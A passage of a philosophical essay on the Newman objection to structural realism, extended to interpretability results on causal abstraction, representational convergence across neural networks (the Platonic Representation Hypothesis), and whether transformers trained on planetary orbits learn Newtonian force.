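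Jeffrey Ketland proved the general result in 2004. As he states it in *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013), a theory's Ramsey sentence is true if and only if the theory has an empirically correct model with as many unobservable things as there actually are. A model is a collection of things and relations that makes the theory's statements true, and it is empirically correct if it agrees with the facts about observable things. Given such a model, we can pair its unobservable things with the real ones and copy its relations across, as we did with the neutrinos.

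Demopoulos and Friedman had required only that the theory be consistent, that its observational consequences be true, and that there be the right number of things. In *Does the Truth of a Ramsey Sentence Reduce to its Observational Consequences?* (2013), Ketland points out that this isn't quite enough to make the Ramsey sentence true. His original counterexample comes from the logic of truth, but an endless row of beads also works. Suppose we have a theory on which the first bead isn't charged, a bead right after an uncharged bead isn't charged either, and some bead is charged. In first-order logic, which logicians normally use for such results, nothing false about the visible row follows from this theory, because first-order logic can't express that we can reach every bead by counting from the first. But we can reach every bead this way, so no property fits the theory's description, and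 its Ramsey sentence is false.

Ketland also points out that a Ramsey sentence both specifies how many things there are and implies that the theory is right about what we observe. This corrects a common account of the objection, which Worrall gave in 2007, on which the sentence specifies only the number of things. The objection is that these two claims are nearly all the sentence implies, so a structural realist who believes only the Ramsey sentence believes hardly more than van Fraassen, who isn't a realist.

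If that is right, Worrall loses his middle position. The Ramsey sentence of Fresnel's theory says that *some* quantities obey his equations and are connected with brightness as he described. That is true as long as the theory predicts brightness correctly and enough things exist, so it can't explain why he was right about the bright spot. Replacing theories with their Ramsey sentences also removes real disagreements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions an argument by Jane English (1973) that two Ramsey sentences can't contradict each other if they have the same observational consequences. Fresnel and MacCullagh could predict the same reflections while disagreeing about the direction in which the ether vibrates, but their Ramsey sentences would not contradict each other.

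However, Newman's objection doesn't make the comparison between Fresnel's and Maxwell's equations trivial, because we have both sets of equations and they might not have matched. The same is true of the translation theorem, which compares two given models of the same observations. The objection applies when we go from the equations to a claim about the world.

### Accepting the result

Some structural realists accept most of this but deny that it matters. Worrall and Elie Zahar agree that a Ramsey sentence expresses only a theory's empirical content, but they think that this content, as they understand it, is enough for a kind of realism. Ketland objects that some replies depend on a much stricter definition of empiricism than van Fraassen's, one that would limit the empiricist to observed regularities. Votsis, in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, argues that the charge of triviality doesn't show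 that structural claims are uninformative, and that they may be the most we can hope for. That may be true, but it would mean that we can hope for less than Worrall suggested.

*Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* distinguishes two readings of Russell. On the first, we know only that some relations have a certain structure. On the second, we know the structure of the actual relations, but not which things occupy which places in it. The second kind of knowledge is far from trivial. If we learn that a particular relation on four objects is a complete ordering, we rule out all but 24 of the 65,536 possibilities, even though we don't know which object comes first. But we need some way to pick out that relation other than by its structure, or we are back to the first reading.

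### Limiting which relations count

One way to pick out the right relations is to keep some of the theory's words. Pierre Cruse, and Joseph Melia with Juha Saatsi, point out that words such as "extended" apply to both observable and unobservable things, so we needn't replace them when we form the Ramsey sentence. If we also keep "contains" in the phlogiston example, the distant neutrinos no longer satisfy the sentence, because the logs don't contain them. Three molecules, one from each log, still would. Demopoulos replied that even with these words kept, the Ramsey sentence adds nothing to the theory's observational content except a claim about how many things there are. That seems too strong in this example, because the sentence would be false if the logs had no unobservable parts, however many unobservable things there were elsewhere. But the structuralist now claims to know that some unobservable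 things are inside logs, which is more than structure.

Melia and Saatsi also suggest that we count only natural or causally significant properties. This rules out "one of these three molecules". If the theory covered only logs and stones, cellulose would still make its Ramsey sentence true, since logs contain it and stones don't. But the phlogiston theory also covered sulphur, charcoal and metals, which have no ingredient in common that all incombustible things lack. So the full theory's restricted Ramsey sentence is false, as it should be.

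This is a considerable improvement, but it depends on the theory's connections with observation. Without them, "some natural relation puts these four bodies in order" is still nearly empty, since any four bodies of different masses satisfy it. Newman had anticipated this problem. Even if we could separate important relations from trivial ones, he said, we would need evidence that some structures have no important relation to match them, and he expected that every structure would have one.

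Demopoulos objects that theories can make significant claims about properties that aren't natural. Weeds, for instance, aren't a natural kind, but a farmer can still say something informative about what they do to a crop. This is a good reason not to treat naturalness as a general account of what makes a claim meaningful, though a structural realist could still use it for physics. The larger problem is that the realist has to know which relations are natural or causal, and a structural description doesn't include that information. *Some Model-Theoretic Remarks on the Ramsey Sentence* similarly concludes that an adjusted Ramsey sentence can mark out a position between realism and instrumentalism, but that "structuralism" isn't a good name for it.

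Floridi's *A Defence of Informational Structural Realism* cites a related suggestion from Esfeld and Lam, that their view may escape Newman's problem because the things that stand in the relations are concrete. It is hard to see how this helps, because, as Demopoulos and Friedman stress, the problem arises after we have settled which things we are talking about. Logs and neutrinos are concrete, and we could still pair them however we liked.

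### Relations of dependence

Ladyman and Ross say that the objection doesn't affect ontic structural realism because they don't regard a relation as a set of pairs. The structure they believe in is modal, so it includes what would happen under other conditions. If someone destroyed one of the distant neutrinos, the log paired with it would burn just the same, so the pairing has the right pattern but not the right modal structure.

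Woodward's *Explanation, Truth and Structural Realism* gives a more detailed account of such structure, identifying it with relations of dependence, or how one quantity would change if we intervened on another. In Newton's theory, the force between two bodies depends on their masses and the distance between them. Dependence also occurs where there are no equations, as in the hypothesis that the symptoms of schizophrenia depend on the brain removing too many of its connections. Woodward thinks an explanation has to get these relations approximately right, but doesn't have to get the theory's ontology right.

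Woodward also shows how we could learn about something unobservable in this way. Suppose *X* and *Y* are correlated, neither causes the other, and nothing observable causes both. If the correlation has an explanation, something unobservable causes both. This is a claim that something exists with a certain place in a structure, much like a Ramsey sentence, but it isn't trivial because we have kept the word "causes". If we asked only for *some* variable that makes *X* and *Y* independent once we know it, *X* itself would qualify.

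This reply also requires knowledge of more than structure, since we have to know that the relation is one of dependence. Woodward can accept this because he doesn't claim that we can know only relations. Worrall could accept it too, if he gave up the claim that we know *nothing* about the nature of unobservable things. He would still believe much less than a standard realist. From Fresnel's equations, we would know how the reflected wave depends on the angle and the glass, but we wouldn't have to believe anything about what the wave is made of.

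### Doing without Ramsey sentences

The remaining option is to deny that a Ramsey sentence is the right way to state a theory's content. Many philosophers treat a theory as a family of mathematical models rather than a set of sentences. This avoids the Ramsey sentence, but we still have to explain how a model represents the world. If it does so by sharing the world's structure, Newman's argument applies again, because any large enough collection has the same structure as the model under some relation. Demopoulos argued in 2003 that van Fraassen's structural empiricism has this problem.

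A standard realist can say instead that theoretical words such as "electron" have meanings of their own, which we lose when we replace them with "something". Then the phlogiston theory is false even if its Ramsey sentence is true. Demopoulos insists on this difference between a theory and its Ramsey sentence. But a structural realist who gives this answer must explain what "electron" and "ether" refer to, which is the question Worrall wanted to avoid.

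### Matching a network to an algorithm

A result about neural networks has much the same form as Newman's. A network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers. To find out which algorithm a network carries out, researchers often use a method called causal abstraction. They look for a map between the network's numbers and the steps of a proposed algorithm, then check whether changing one has the same effect as changing the other. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what such a match shows if the map can be as complicated as we like.

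One task gives a network four items and asks whether (*x*₁ = *x*₂) = (*x*₃ = *x*₄). The answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. One possible algorithm checks the left pair, checks the right pair, and then compares the results. To test whether a network works like this, we look for an invertible map that rewrites a layer's numbers so that one block of them represents whether the left pair matches. We run the network on A, A, B, B, for which the answer is yes. Then we replace the block with its value for C, D, E, E, where the left pair doesn't match, translate back into the layer's original numbers, and let the network finish. If the network follows the algorithm, the answer should change to no. The share of such swaps that give the predicted answer is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

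Sutter and colleagues proved that if we allow any invertible map, we can match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves it. They make five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different numbers in every layer.
- Some setting of each layer's numbers would produce each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
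- The network solves the task.

Roughly, a layer's numbers contain enough information to identify the input, so a sufficiently complicated map can itself compute what the algorithm would do with that input. After a swap, the map can then supply numbers that make the rest of the network give the right answer.

The experiments suggest that this can happen in practice, even when the network can't solve the task. On the matching task, a non-linear map reached over 80% accuracy on an untrained network with random weights. Another task used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The language models had between 31 million and 410 million parameters, and only the two largest learned to do this. Yet non-linear maps matched randomly initialised models of every size to the algorithm perfectly. The largest model began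 to learn the task around training step 3,000, but a complex enough map gave near-perfect accuracy throughout training.

Sutter and colleagues don't cite Newman, but both identify a weakness in claims that require only that some relation or map exists. Newman argues that there is always some relation that gives a large enough collection the structure we want, and Sutter and colleagues argue that there is nearly always some map that makes a network match the algorithm we want. *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements* (2023), which compares language models with recordings of brain activity, responds to a version of Newman's objection from Mollo and Millière. It replies that a match is far from trivial if we restrict the relations properly, and that its own comparison uses the same relation on both sides.

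The network result also raises a difficulty for the modal reply to Newman. Causal abstraction already concerns what would happen if we changed something inside the network, so it is about dependence and not just a static pattern. The match still becomes trivial when nothing limits the choice of variables, although the theorem covers only swaps of values that some input could produce, not every possible change. So it isn't enough to say that some variables depend on each other in a certain way. Woodward's examples avoid this problem because we can identify masses and distances before we ask how the force depends on them.

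Researchers usually restrict the map to linear functions, which can rotate a layer's numbers but can't bend them. This restriction plays the same role as limiting Newman's relations to natural ones. With linear maps, accuracy on the sentence task came close to perfect only for the fully trained model and roughly followed the model's own performance. But the restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is good evidence that they don't always. Sutter and colleagues say they lean towards the linear assumption because of the results but can't formally justify it. Even a linear map sometimes scored higher than the network it was supposed to describe, so it may have been solving part of the task itself.

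A better safeguard may be to test the map on cases unlike those used to find it. When Sutter and colleagues fitted a map to sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, its accuracy was low. Such a test is like Worrall's demand for novel predictions, since a flexible enough map will match the swaps it was fitted to, no matter what the network does. But the new cases have to be different enough, because the maps for random networks also did well on examples the researchers had held back, and failed only when the names were new.

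## Whether trained networks share structure, categories or both

Researchers comparing two networks can avoid the problem of the unrestricted map by giving both the same inputs and checking whether they treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. A network treats two inputs as similar if its representations of them, the lists of numbers it produces, are close together. Researchers therefore don't have to match the numbers in one network's lists to those in the other's.

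Two networks can represent the same similarities between things but sort those things into different categories. Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue where English has one, but speakers of both languages would say that sky blue is closer to navy than to orange. Networks can also share categories but differ on similarities, just as two children may both sort animals correctly into birds and fish but disagree about whether a penguin is more like a duck or an owl. A structural realist cares mainly about shared similarities. The natural abstraction hypothesis is about concepts, so it also requires some shared categories.

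### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The recent debate starts with *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which claims that networks with different designs, training data and types of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. In the analogy, a photograph and a sentence about the same scene are both shadows of it, and a network that learns from enough of either should recover the reality behind them. Huh and colleagues relate their hypothesis to convergent realism, the position that Laudan attacked.

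"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect networks' representations to converge. Few representations work well for many tasks, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, and larger ones do so more strongly, which should stop two large networks from fitting the same data in different complicated ways.

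Their main measure counts mutual nearest neighbours:

1. Choose some items that both networks can process. For a vision model and a language model, these are images with captions.
2. For each item, list the *k* items closest to it in the first network, and do the same for the second.
3. Count how many items appear on both lists, divide by *k*, and take the average over all items.

Suppose that two models each place five things on a line, with the invented positions below, and that *k* is 2. (Real representations contain hundreds or thousands of numbers.)

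| | Vision model: position | Vision model: two nearest | Language model: position | Language model: two nearest | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wolf | 0 | dog, cat | 4 | sheep, dog | 1 |
| dog | 1 | wolf, cat | 1 | cat, wolf | 2 |
| cat | 3 | dog, wolf | 0 | dog, wolf | 2 |
| sheep | 7 | cloud, cat | 6 | wolf, dog | 0 |
| cloud | 9 | sheep, cat | 20 | sheep, wolf | 1 |

The models share 6 of a possible 10 neighbours, so the score is 0.6. This is hardly better than chance, because unrelated models score *k*/(*n* − 1) on average with *n* items, which is 0.5 here.

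The two models also suggest different categories. If we split each line at its widest gap, the sheep falls with the cloud in the vision model and with the other animals in the language model. The neighbour score doesn't capture this difference, because it is calculated without splitting the line.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models. Those that did well on many visual tasks had similar representations, while the weak ones varied more. They then compared vision models with language models on images and captions from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its nearest neighbours among the captions matched the vision models' nearest neighbours among the images. Language models that matched the vision models more closely also did better at common-sense reasoning and mathematics. This resembles the no-miracles argument, since it connects success with convergence.

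The highest score in the Wikipedia comparison was only 0.16, meaning that the models shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. That is still about sixteen times the overlap expected from unrelated models, which is just under 0.01 with 1,024 images and ten neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference.

### Convergence in an idealised world

They also have a mathematical argument, for a world that consists of separate events. For two observations *a* and *b*, consider

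log [P(*a* | *b* is nearby) / P(*a*)].

If dogs appear in 1% of observations but in 20% of those near an observation of a lead, the pointwise mutual information between dogs and leads is log 20, or about 3. If two things occur independently, it is log 1 = 0.

A contrastive learner learns to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together from random pairs. Under mild conditions, it does this best when the similarity between the representations of two observations equals their pointwise mutual information plus a constant. Pointwise mutual information is the logarithm of how many times more often the two occur together than they would by chance. Suppose that every event has exactly one picture and one sentence, and that neither loses any information. Two pictures then occur together as often as the two corresponding sentences do, so a learner that sees only pictures and one that sees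 only sentences will learn the same similarities.

This result is about structure because it covers pairs of observations and doesn't determine where any category ends. The assumption that no information is lost is also unrealistic. Huh and colleagues point out that it's hard to convey "I believe in the freedom of speech" in a picture. In line with their argument, they found that longer, more detailed captions improved the match between language and vision models.

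The argument supports realism less than it seems to, because the learners recover how often things occur together in their observations, rather than in the world. If photographers and writers both preferred dogs to beetles, the two learners would agree just as well, but what they agreed on would partly reflect that shared preference.

### Correcting for chance

Chance agreement is a bigger problem for other measures. The best known is centred kernel alignment, a global measure that compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs, whereas counting neighbours is local. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that centred kernel alignment between unrelated networks rises with the length of the representations relative to the number of test inputs. Larger models usually have longer representations, so this effect makes them look more alike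 than they are.

Depth causes a similar problem. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each allow 144 comparisons, and two with 48 layers allow 2,304, so deeper networks have more chances to match by luck.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both problems by shuffling the captions among the images and finding the best match again. They did this many times and took the value τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. A real score *s* becomes (*s* − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if *s* is below τ. For example, if τ is 0.3, a score of 0.4 shrinks to 0.14.

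Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with captions. It lowered the correlation between centred kernel alignment and language model quality from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. The models did not agree about exact distances, even between close neighbours. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on which inputs are near which others, and they call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Aristotle's account of relatives. It is weaker than the Platonic version, because networks that agreed about all distances would also agree about neighbours.

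Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction may itself have removed the global trend. In an invented example, a small language model's best layer scores 0.30 and the highest chance value among its layers is 0.10, so its corrected score is 0.22. A larger model's best layer scores 0.36, but another of its layers has a chance value of 0.30, which the correction in effect subtracts. The larger model's corrected score is therefore only 0.09, even if chance contributes almost nothing to its best layer's score.

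Something like this seems to have happened in the first LLaMA family of language models, where the correction changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared the middle or last layers instead of searching for the best match, the trend kept its direction after correction. Neighbour counts don't have this problem, because the agreement expected by chance is the same for every layer. So the evidence for local agreement is fairly solid, but nobody yet knows whether networks converge globally.

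### The scale of the agreement

"Local" is a slightly misleading word for what the networks share. In *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), Koepke and colleagues repeated the neighbour test on much larger collections, including one of a million images with captions. The score fell sharply when they compared only ten neighbours, but not when they increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the size of the collection. They concluded that the shared structure is coarse.

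Shi and colleagues reply that the larger test measures something different, since ten neighbours are the nearest 1% of 1,024 images but the nearest 0.001% of a million. Both sides can be right, because the networks agree to some extent about which 1% of images are most like a given one, but much less about finer distinctions within that 1%. Among 1,024 assorted Wikipedia images, the ten nearest to a spaniel are probably other animals rather than other spaniels. If so, the "local" agreement is at about the scale of everyday categories.

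*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that networks also converge on a more global structure, the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. But each tree must include the link from every input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that such links made up about 88% of the links shared by vision and language models, so the finding about trees mostly repeats the result about neighbours.

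Networks can also share more than neighbours and still differ over distances. Shi and colleagues proved this for two contrastive learners in a small artificial world. The learners have different training objectives, and with enough data, a squared distance *D* in one corresponds to

2(1 − exp(−*D*/2*t*))

in the other, where *t* is a constant. With *t* = 0.5, squared distances of 0.5, 1 and 2 become 0.79, 1.26 and 1.73. The order is the same, so the learners agree about every neighbour. But the largest value is now only 2.2 times the smallest, instead of 4 times. The pattern that Gröger and colleagues reported could therefore arise between learners that have learned exactly the same relation. How far this applies to real networks is unclear, because tests on networks outside the theorems' assumptions contradicted several of the predictions that Shi and colleagues had derived from their models.

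If two networks put all distances between inputs in the same order, they also share a hierarchy of possible categories. Joining the two closest inputs, then the next closest, and so on, produces the same tree of nested groups for both networks. Their categories could still come from different levels of that tree, such as "dog" in one network and "spaniel" in the other. If the networks share only which inputs are neighbours, even their trees may differ.

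### Matching without a key

In all these tests, the researchers know which caption belongs to which image. A harder test is to hide this information and recover it from the similarities alone. Schnaus and colleagues did this with a vision model and a language model, as Ramidi and Scharp (2026) describe in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*. Ten classes of object and ten names can be paired in 3,628,800 ways. The researchers looked for the pairing under which the two sets of similarities fit best, and in small tests the pairing they found was sometimes completely right. When they used the method to label images in a standard test set, it was right 51.1% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

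Some pairing always fits best, as Newman would have pointed out. But the researchers could check the best pairing against the true one, and the two matched much better than chance. So the similarities must contain a good deal of information about which word goes with which kind of image.

Aho and colleagues obtained a related result with a model of how children learn words. The model was given some words paired with their images, and matched two new words with two new images by comparing each with the pairs it already had. It was right about 80% of the time with 21 learned concepts and about 90% with 83, compared with 50% for guessing. Learning the concepts in roughly the order that children do worked better than a random order.

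In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Rishi Jha and colleagues went further and translated one model's embeddings, its representations of whole pieces of text, into another's without any paired examples. Rusnak (2025), in *Representing Beauty*, takes this to show that the models agree on more than which texts are neighbours, since the geometry has to contain enough information for translation. That seems fair, and the translator can't memorise the right answers because it has no pairs to copy. But the models all learn from text that people wrote, much of it probably similar.

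The experiments of Schnaus and Aho also start with the categories we might have hoped they would find. The researchers chose the classes and their names, and the models only had to match them up.

### Broad categories and fine distinctions

Du and colleagues tested whether networks form human categories by comparing them with people on an odd-one-out task, which involves picking the object that fits least well from a set of three. Ramidi and Scharp report that the study used 4.7 million such judgements about 1,854 objects, from people, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision, a model that also processes images. From each set of judgements, Du and colleagues derived 66 dimensions on which every object has a score. Many of the models' dimensions were easy to interpret, such as "animal-related", and the models' results aligned strongly with those from people.

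Things score higher or lower on a dimension like "animal-related", with no boundary, so it is not quite a category. But it does show that the models' similarities are organised around roughly the classes people use.

In *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), Chen Shani and colleagues compared the groupings implicit in language models with data from classic psychological experiments on how people categorize things. The models reproduced people's broad categories well above chance, but were much worse at matching their judgments of typicality, such as that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. This fits the results on large image collections, where networks also agreed more at a coarse scale than at a fine one.

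Other evidence suggests that learning one set of category boundaries can make a network's similarities less like those of other networks. The similarities in CLIP, a vision model that learns from images with captions, matched those in language models more closely than the similarities in other vision models did. Huh and colleagues found that further training to sort images into the fixed classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, weakened this match.

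Networks can agree on which colours are similar without agreeing on where to divide them into categories. Huh and colleagues estimated how similar colours are from how often they occur together in images, and compared the result with language models' representations of colour words. Both roughly matched the layout of colours in human perception, but that layout doesn't determine whether light and dark blue are one colour or two.

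Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, use a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor to explain why measures of agreement can't settle where a category ends. Suppose an internal state occurs when a dog is in view, and also when a horse is in view in poor light. We could say that the state represents dogs and is sometimes mistaken, or that it represents dogs-or-horses-in-poor-light and is never mistaken. These are different categories, but the state occurs on the same occasions either way. If a second network has a matching state, the same question arises there.

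They suggest looking at what the system does with the state. If a dog-walking robot puts a lead on whatever produces the state, and this goes badly with horses, we have a reason to call the horse cases mistakes. Researchers would then need to trace how a network uses its representations in particular tasks, not just compare the representations.

### Shared data or a shared world

If networks do agree to a considerable extent, critics of the Platonic hypothesis can attribute the agreement to the training data rather than to the structure of reality. People photograph things they find interesting and write about much the same things, using human categories. Cameras record roughly the wavelengths that human eyes can see. A vision model and a language model may have no training files in common, but both learn from data that people selected. On this view, networks converge on the human-scale world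 as people record it, and a learner with very different data might learn a different structure.

A defender of the hypothesis can reply that people write about dogs because there are dogs, and that human data would be a poor guide to the world only if human interests had distorted it badly. This reply has some force, since the two explanations are compatible. They differ mainly in what they predict about learners whose data don't come from people, so neither the comparison of vision with language nor the effect of longer captions can distinguish between them.

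Networks may also agree because they share training methods. One of the three reasons Huh and colleagues gave for agreement is that networks prefer simple solutions. This preference leads to the truth only if the world is simple in the same way.

Shi and colleagues give a clear example of agreement that comes from the training method. A linear autoencoder compresses its input into a short code and then reconstructs the input from the code. Suppose one network gives three inputs the codes (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 4), so the second input is nearest to the first. Another network might double the first number in every code and halve it during reconstruction. Its codes would be (0, 0), (6, 0) and (0, 4), so the third input would be nearest to the first, but the reconstructions would be identical.

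More data can't remove this difference, since both networks already do the task perfectly. But if the training includes weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, all the best solutions have the same distances. In this model, then, the distances in two networks match because of how people trained them. Stretching affects neighbours less than distances, because neighbours stay the same if the stretching is mild.

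The choice of test inputs matters too. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that a representation depends on both the model and its input data, so the models and their capacity are unlikely to explain all of the agreement. Rusnak's experiment may illustrate this. He found that vision models agree more about photographs that people had rated as beautiful than about ugly ones, and he concludes that beauty has a basis in reality. But people probably take and share more beautiful photographs, so the models may agree more about them because they were trained on more of them.

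Three other kinds of evidence do more to separate the explanations:

- *Monkeys.* Cichy and colleagues compared recordings of human brain activity with recordings from macaques for the same 92 images of objects. Ramidi and Scharp report that the patterns of similarity were correlated. Macaques don't read or choose what to photograph, so human culture can't be the whole explanation. But they have similar eyes and brains to ours.
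- *Smells.* Kumar and colleagues found that chemically similar molecules tend to get similar descriptions, such as "citrus" or "woody". A program that knew only a molecule's chemical features could predict its descriptions with a score of 0.7 to 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. So at least some human descriptions follow differences that are there in the chemistry.
- *Molecules and materials.* Sathya Edamadaka and colleagues (2025) compared nearly sixty scientific models, some of which take molecules as text codes and others as the positions of atoms. The models represented the same molecules in similar ways, and models of the forces between atoms became more alike as they became more accurate.

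The work on molecules is probably the best evidence that a shared world produces some of the agreement between networks, because much of the data comes from physical calculations and very little of it reflects what people find interesting to look at. Human researchers still chose which molecules to study, however. When Edamadaka and colleagues tested structures very unlike the training data, nearly all the models produced similar representations that contained little information. Networks can therefore also agree because they all leave out the same information. Agreement is better evidence of a shared world when the networks also make accurate predictions about the same inputs.

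Ramidi and Scharp think there is good evidence for shared structure, but they accept that it might come from the algorithms, from the way human brains process information, or from conditions on Earth. Researchers could test for human selection by training networks on data about the same things from instruments with quite different ranges, such as sonar and infrared cameras, with nobody choosing the scenes. If those networks also grouped things as we do, human selection would no longer explain the agreement.

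### Realist and other readings

Landau and Keren distinguish a modest and an ambitious reading of the Platonic hypothesis. The modest reading is that networks converge on a statistical model of whatever generates their observations. The ambitious reading is that they recover the structure of reality itself, as convergent realists say science does. Landau and Keren think the evidence supports at most the modest reading, because networks could develop similar structures that are merely useful. This is close to Laudan's objection that a theory's success doesn't warrant belief that its terms refer.

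Rusnak is a realist but rejects the label "Platonic" because Plato's forms exist apart from physical things, whereas networks can only learn from constraints in the physical world. He prefers Aristotle's hylomorphism, on which every physical object is a unity of matter and form. Hylomorphism better describes what Huh and colleagues have in mind, but it doesn't change what anyone should expect to measure. Ramidi and Scharp accept a shared structure but deny that it belongs to a fundamental level of reality. They connect it instead with theories of meaning, because they hold that a representation carries information only through its relations to other representations.

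Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, tried to identify which philosophical position machine-learning researchers assume. He classified five papers by whether they treat the parts of a network as more than nodes in a web of relations, and whether they treat structure as discovered or imposed. He classed three as structural idealism, the view that people impose structure on experience to organise it, and none as structural realism. But Culcu did all the classification alone, and the papers were mostly about interpretability and explanation, not whether networks converge. Huh and colleagues would almost certainly count as realists on his test.

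Most of these experiments do not support Worrall's epistemic structural realism against van Fraassen. The position seems the closest match in the older debate, because the networks agree about relations and the measures leave open what the representations are about. But Worrall's relations hold between unobservable things, such as the oscillating quantities in Fresnel's theory, while most of the experiments test relations between photographs and captions, which anyone can look at. Van Fraassen could accept those results and remain agnostic about everything unobservable. The networks would support Worrall against him only if they agreed about quantities that appear nowhere in their inputs.

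## Whether machine learners recover the laws and entities of physics

If a network trained only on planetary positions comes to rely on force, which is not in its data, it has recovered the kind of unobservable quantity that Worrall and van Fraassen disagree about. Such experiments are the closest we can get to rerunning the history of science. But their designers already know the physics, and recovering it is less significant when they have built more of it into the learner.

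### Accurate orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. They calculated the orbits from Newton's laws, ignoring the planets' pull on each other. The network received the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals and learned to predict the next ones. They gave it no masses, velocities, forces or equations, but they did divide each coordinate into 7,000 bins, which turned out to matter.

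On solar systems that the network hadn't seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position (an R² above 0.9999). For predictions one step ahead, the average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that each planet would stay where it was.

Kepler could also predict orbits very well, using ellipses and no concept of force. To find out whether the network had gone beyond Kepler, Vafa and colleagues looked at how it learned something new. A learner that already works with Newton's quantities should need only a few examples to pick up his law of gravitation, *F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and *r* is the distance between them. The test had four steps:

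1. Train the network further on the true forces at 1% of the points in our own solar system's orbits, and have it predict the rest.
2. Train it on the size of the force in about 10,000 other solar systems.
3. Use symbolic regression, a program that searches for a formula, to relate the predicted forces to the masses and the distance.
4. Repeat the search on five different samples of predictions.

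The predictions in the first step were poor, and the search found five different formulas, none of them like Newton's. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not depend on distance, and another was *F* ∝ sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁). When Vafa and colleagues instead gave a very simple learner the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law all five times.

That comparison puts the network at a slight disadvantage. A light planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, so the positions don't reveal that mass, which Newton's formula requires. But in the first step Vafa and colleagues had rescaled the forces so that the mass didn't matter, and in the second they included two true forces from each test system, which left only the distance to vary. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions reveal the ratio of the masses,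 and the search returned *F* ∝ *m*₁/exp(*r*).

So a learner can predict very accurately without having the right law. This would refute the no-miracles argument if any kind of predictive success counted, but Worrall counts only novel predictions. The test orbits were of the same kind as the ten million in training, and a network with 109 million adjustable parameters has even more freedom to fit the data than an astronomer who can add as many circles as he likes. The network did badly when the task changed from predicting positions to predicting forces, as a realist would expect of something that had only been fitted to orbits. The experiment is a good argument for Worrall's restriction.

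Vafa and colleagues also studied networks trained on move lists from the board game Othello. These networks nearly always predicted legal moves. But when the researchers trained them further to reproduce the board, they often produced a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the real one. Other tests confirmed that the networks tended to put different boards with the same legal next moves into one category. Two such boards can differ in which player has more pieces, but that difference is of little use in predicting the next move, which is all the networks were first trained to do.

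### Kepler's solution and Newton's

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the bins are part of the reason the orbit network failed. A transformer starts with a random list of numbers for each bin, so it has to learn from the data that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. Liu and colleagues examined the network that Vafa and colleagues had released and found that it had learned the bins' positions only roughly. The best weighted sum of each bin's numbers matched the true coordinate with an R² of 0.86. A network that represents positions this imprecisely will struggle to compute distances, let alone an inverse-square force.

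Liu and colleagues trained new networks on ordinary coordinates. They also added noise to the past positions, so that the networks learned to cope with their own small errors. The predictions improved, but force still didn't emerge clearly. It did so only when they changed how many past positions the network could see. They measured this with linear probes, which look for a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers that matches a given quantity:

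| Past positions the network sees | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With a hundred positions, a network can fit an ellipse and continue along it. With two, there is a simple way to use Newton's law instead:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

Suppose a planet moves in a circle of radius 1, in units where the sun's pull at that distance produces an acceleration of 1, and the time step is 0.2. The previous position is (0.980, −0.199), the current one is (1, 0) and the acceleration is (−1, 0). The formula gives the next position as (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places.

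Everything in this formula except the acceleration is simple arithmetic on the two positions. A network that is given only two positions and predicts well therefore almost has to compute something equivalent to the force. Liu and colleagues chose two because they knew that Newton's equation needs no more. They also gave every sun the same mass. Vafa's suns had different masses, so two positions wouldn't have been enough to work out how strongly a particular sun pulls. The restriction to two positions, which Liu and colleagues describe as a minimal assumption, doesn't mention inverse squares, but it does supply a good part of Newton's theory.

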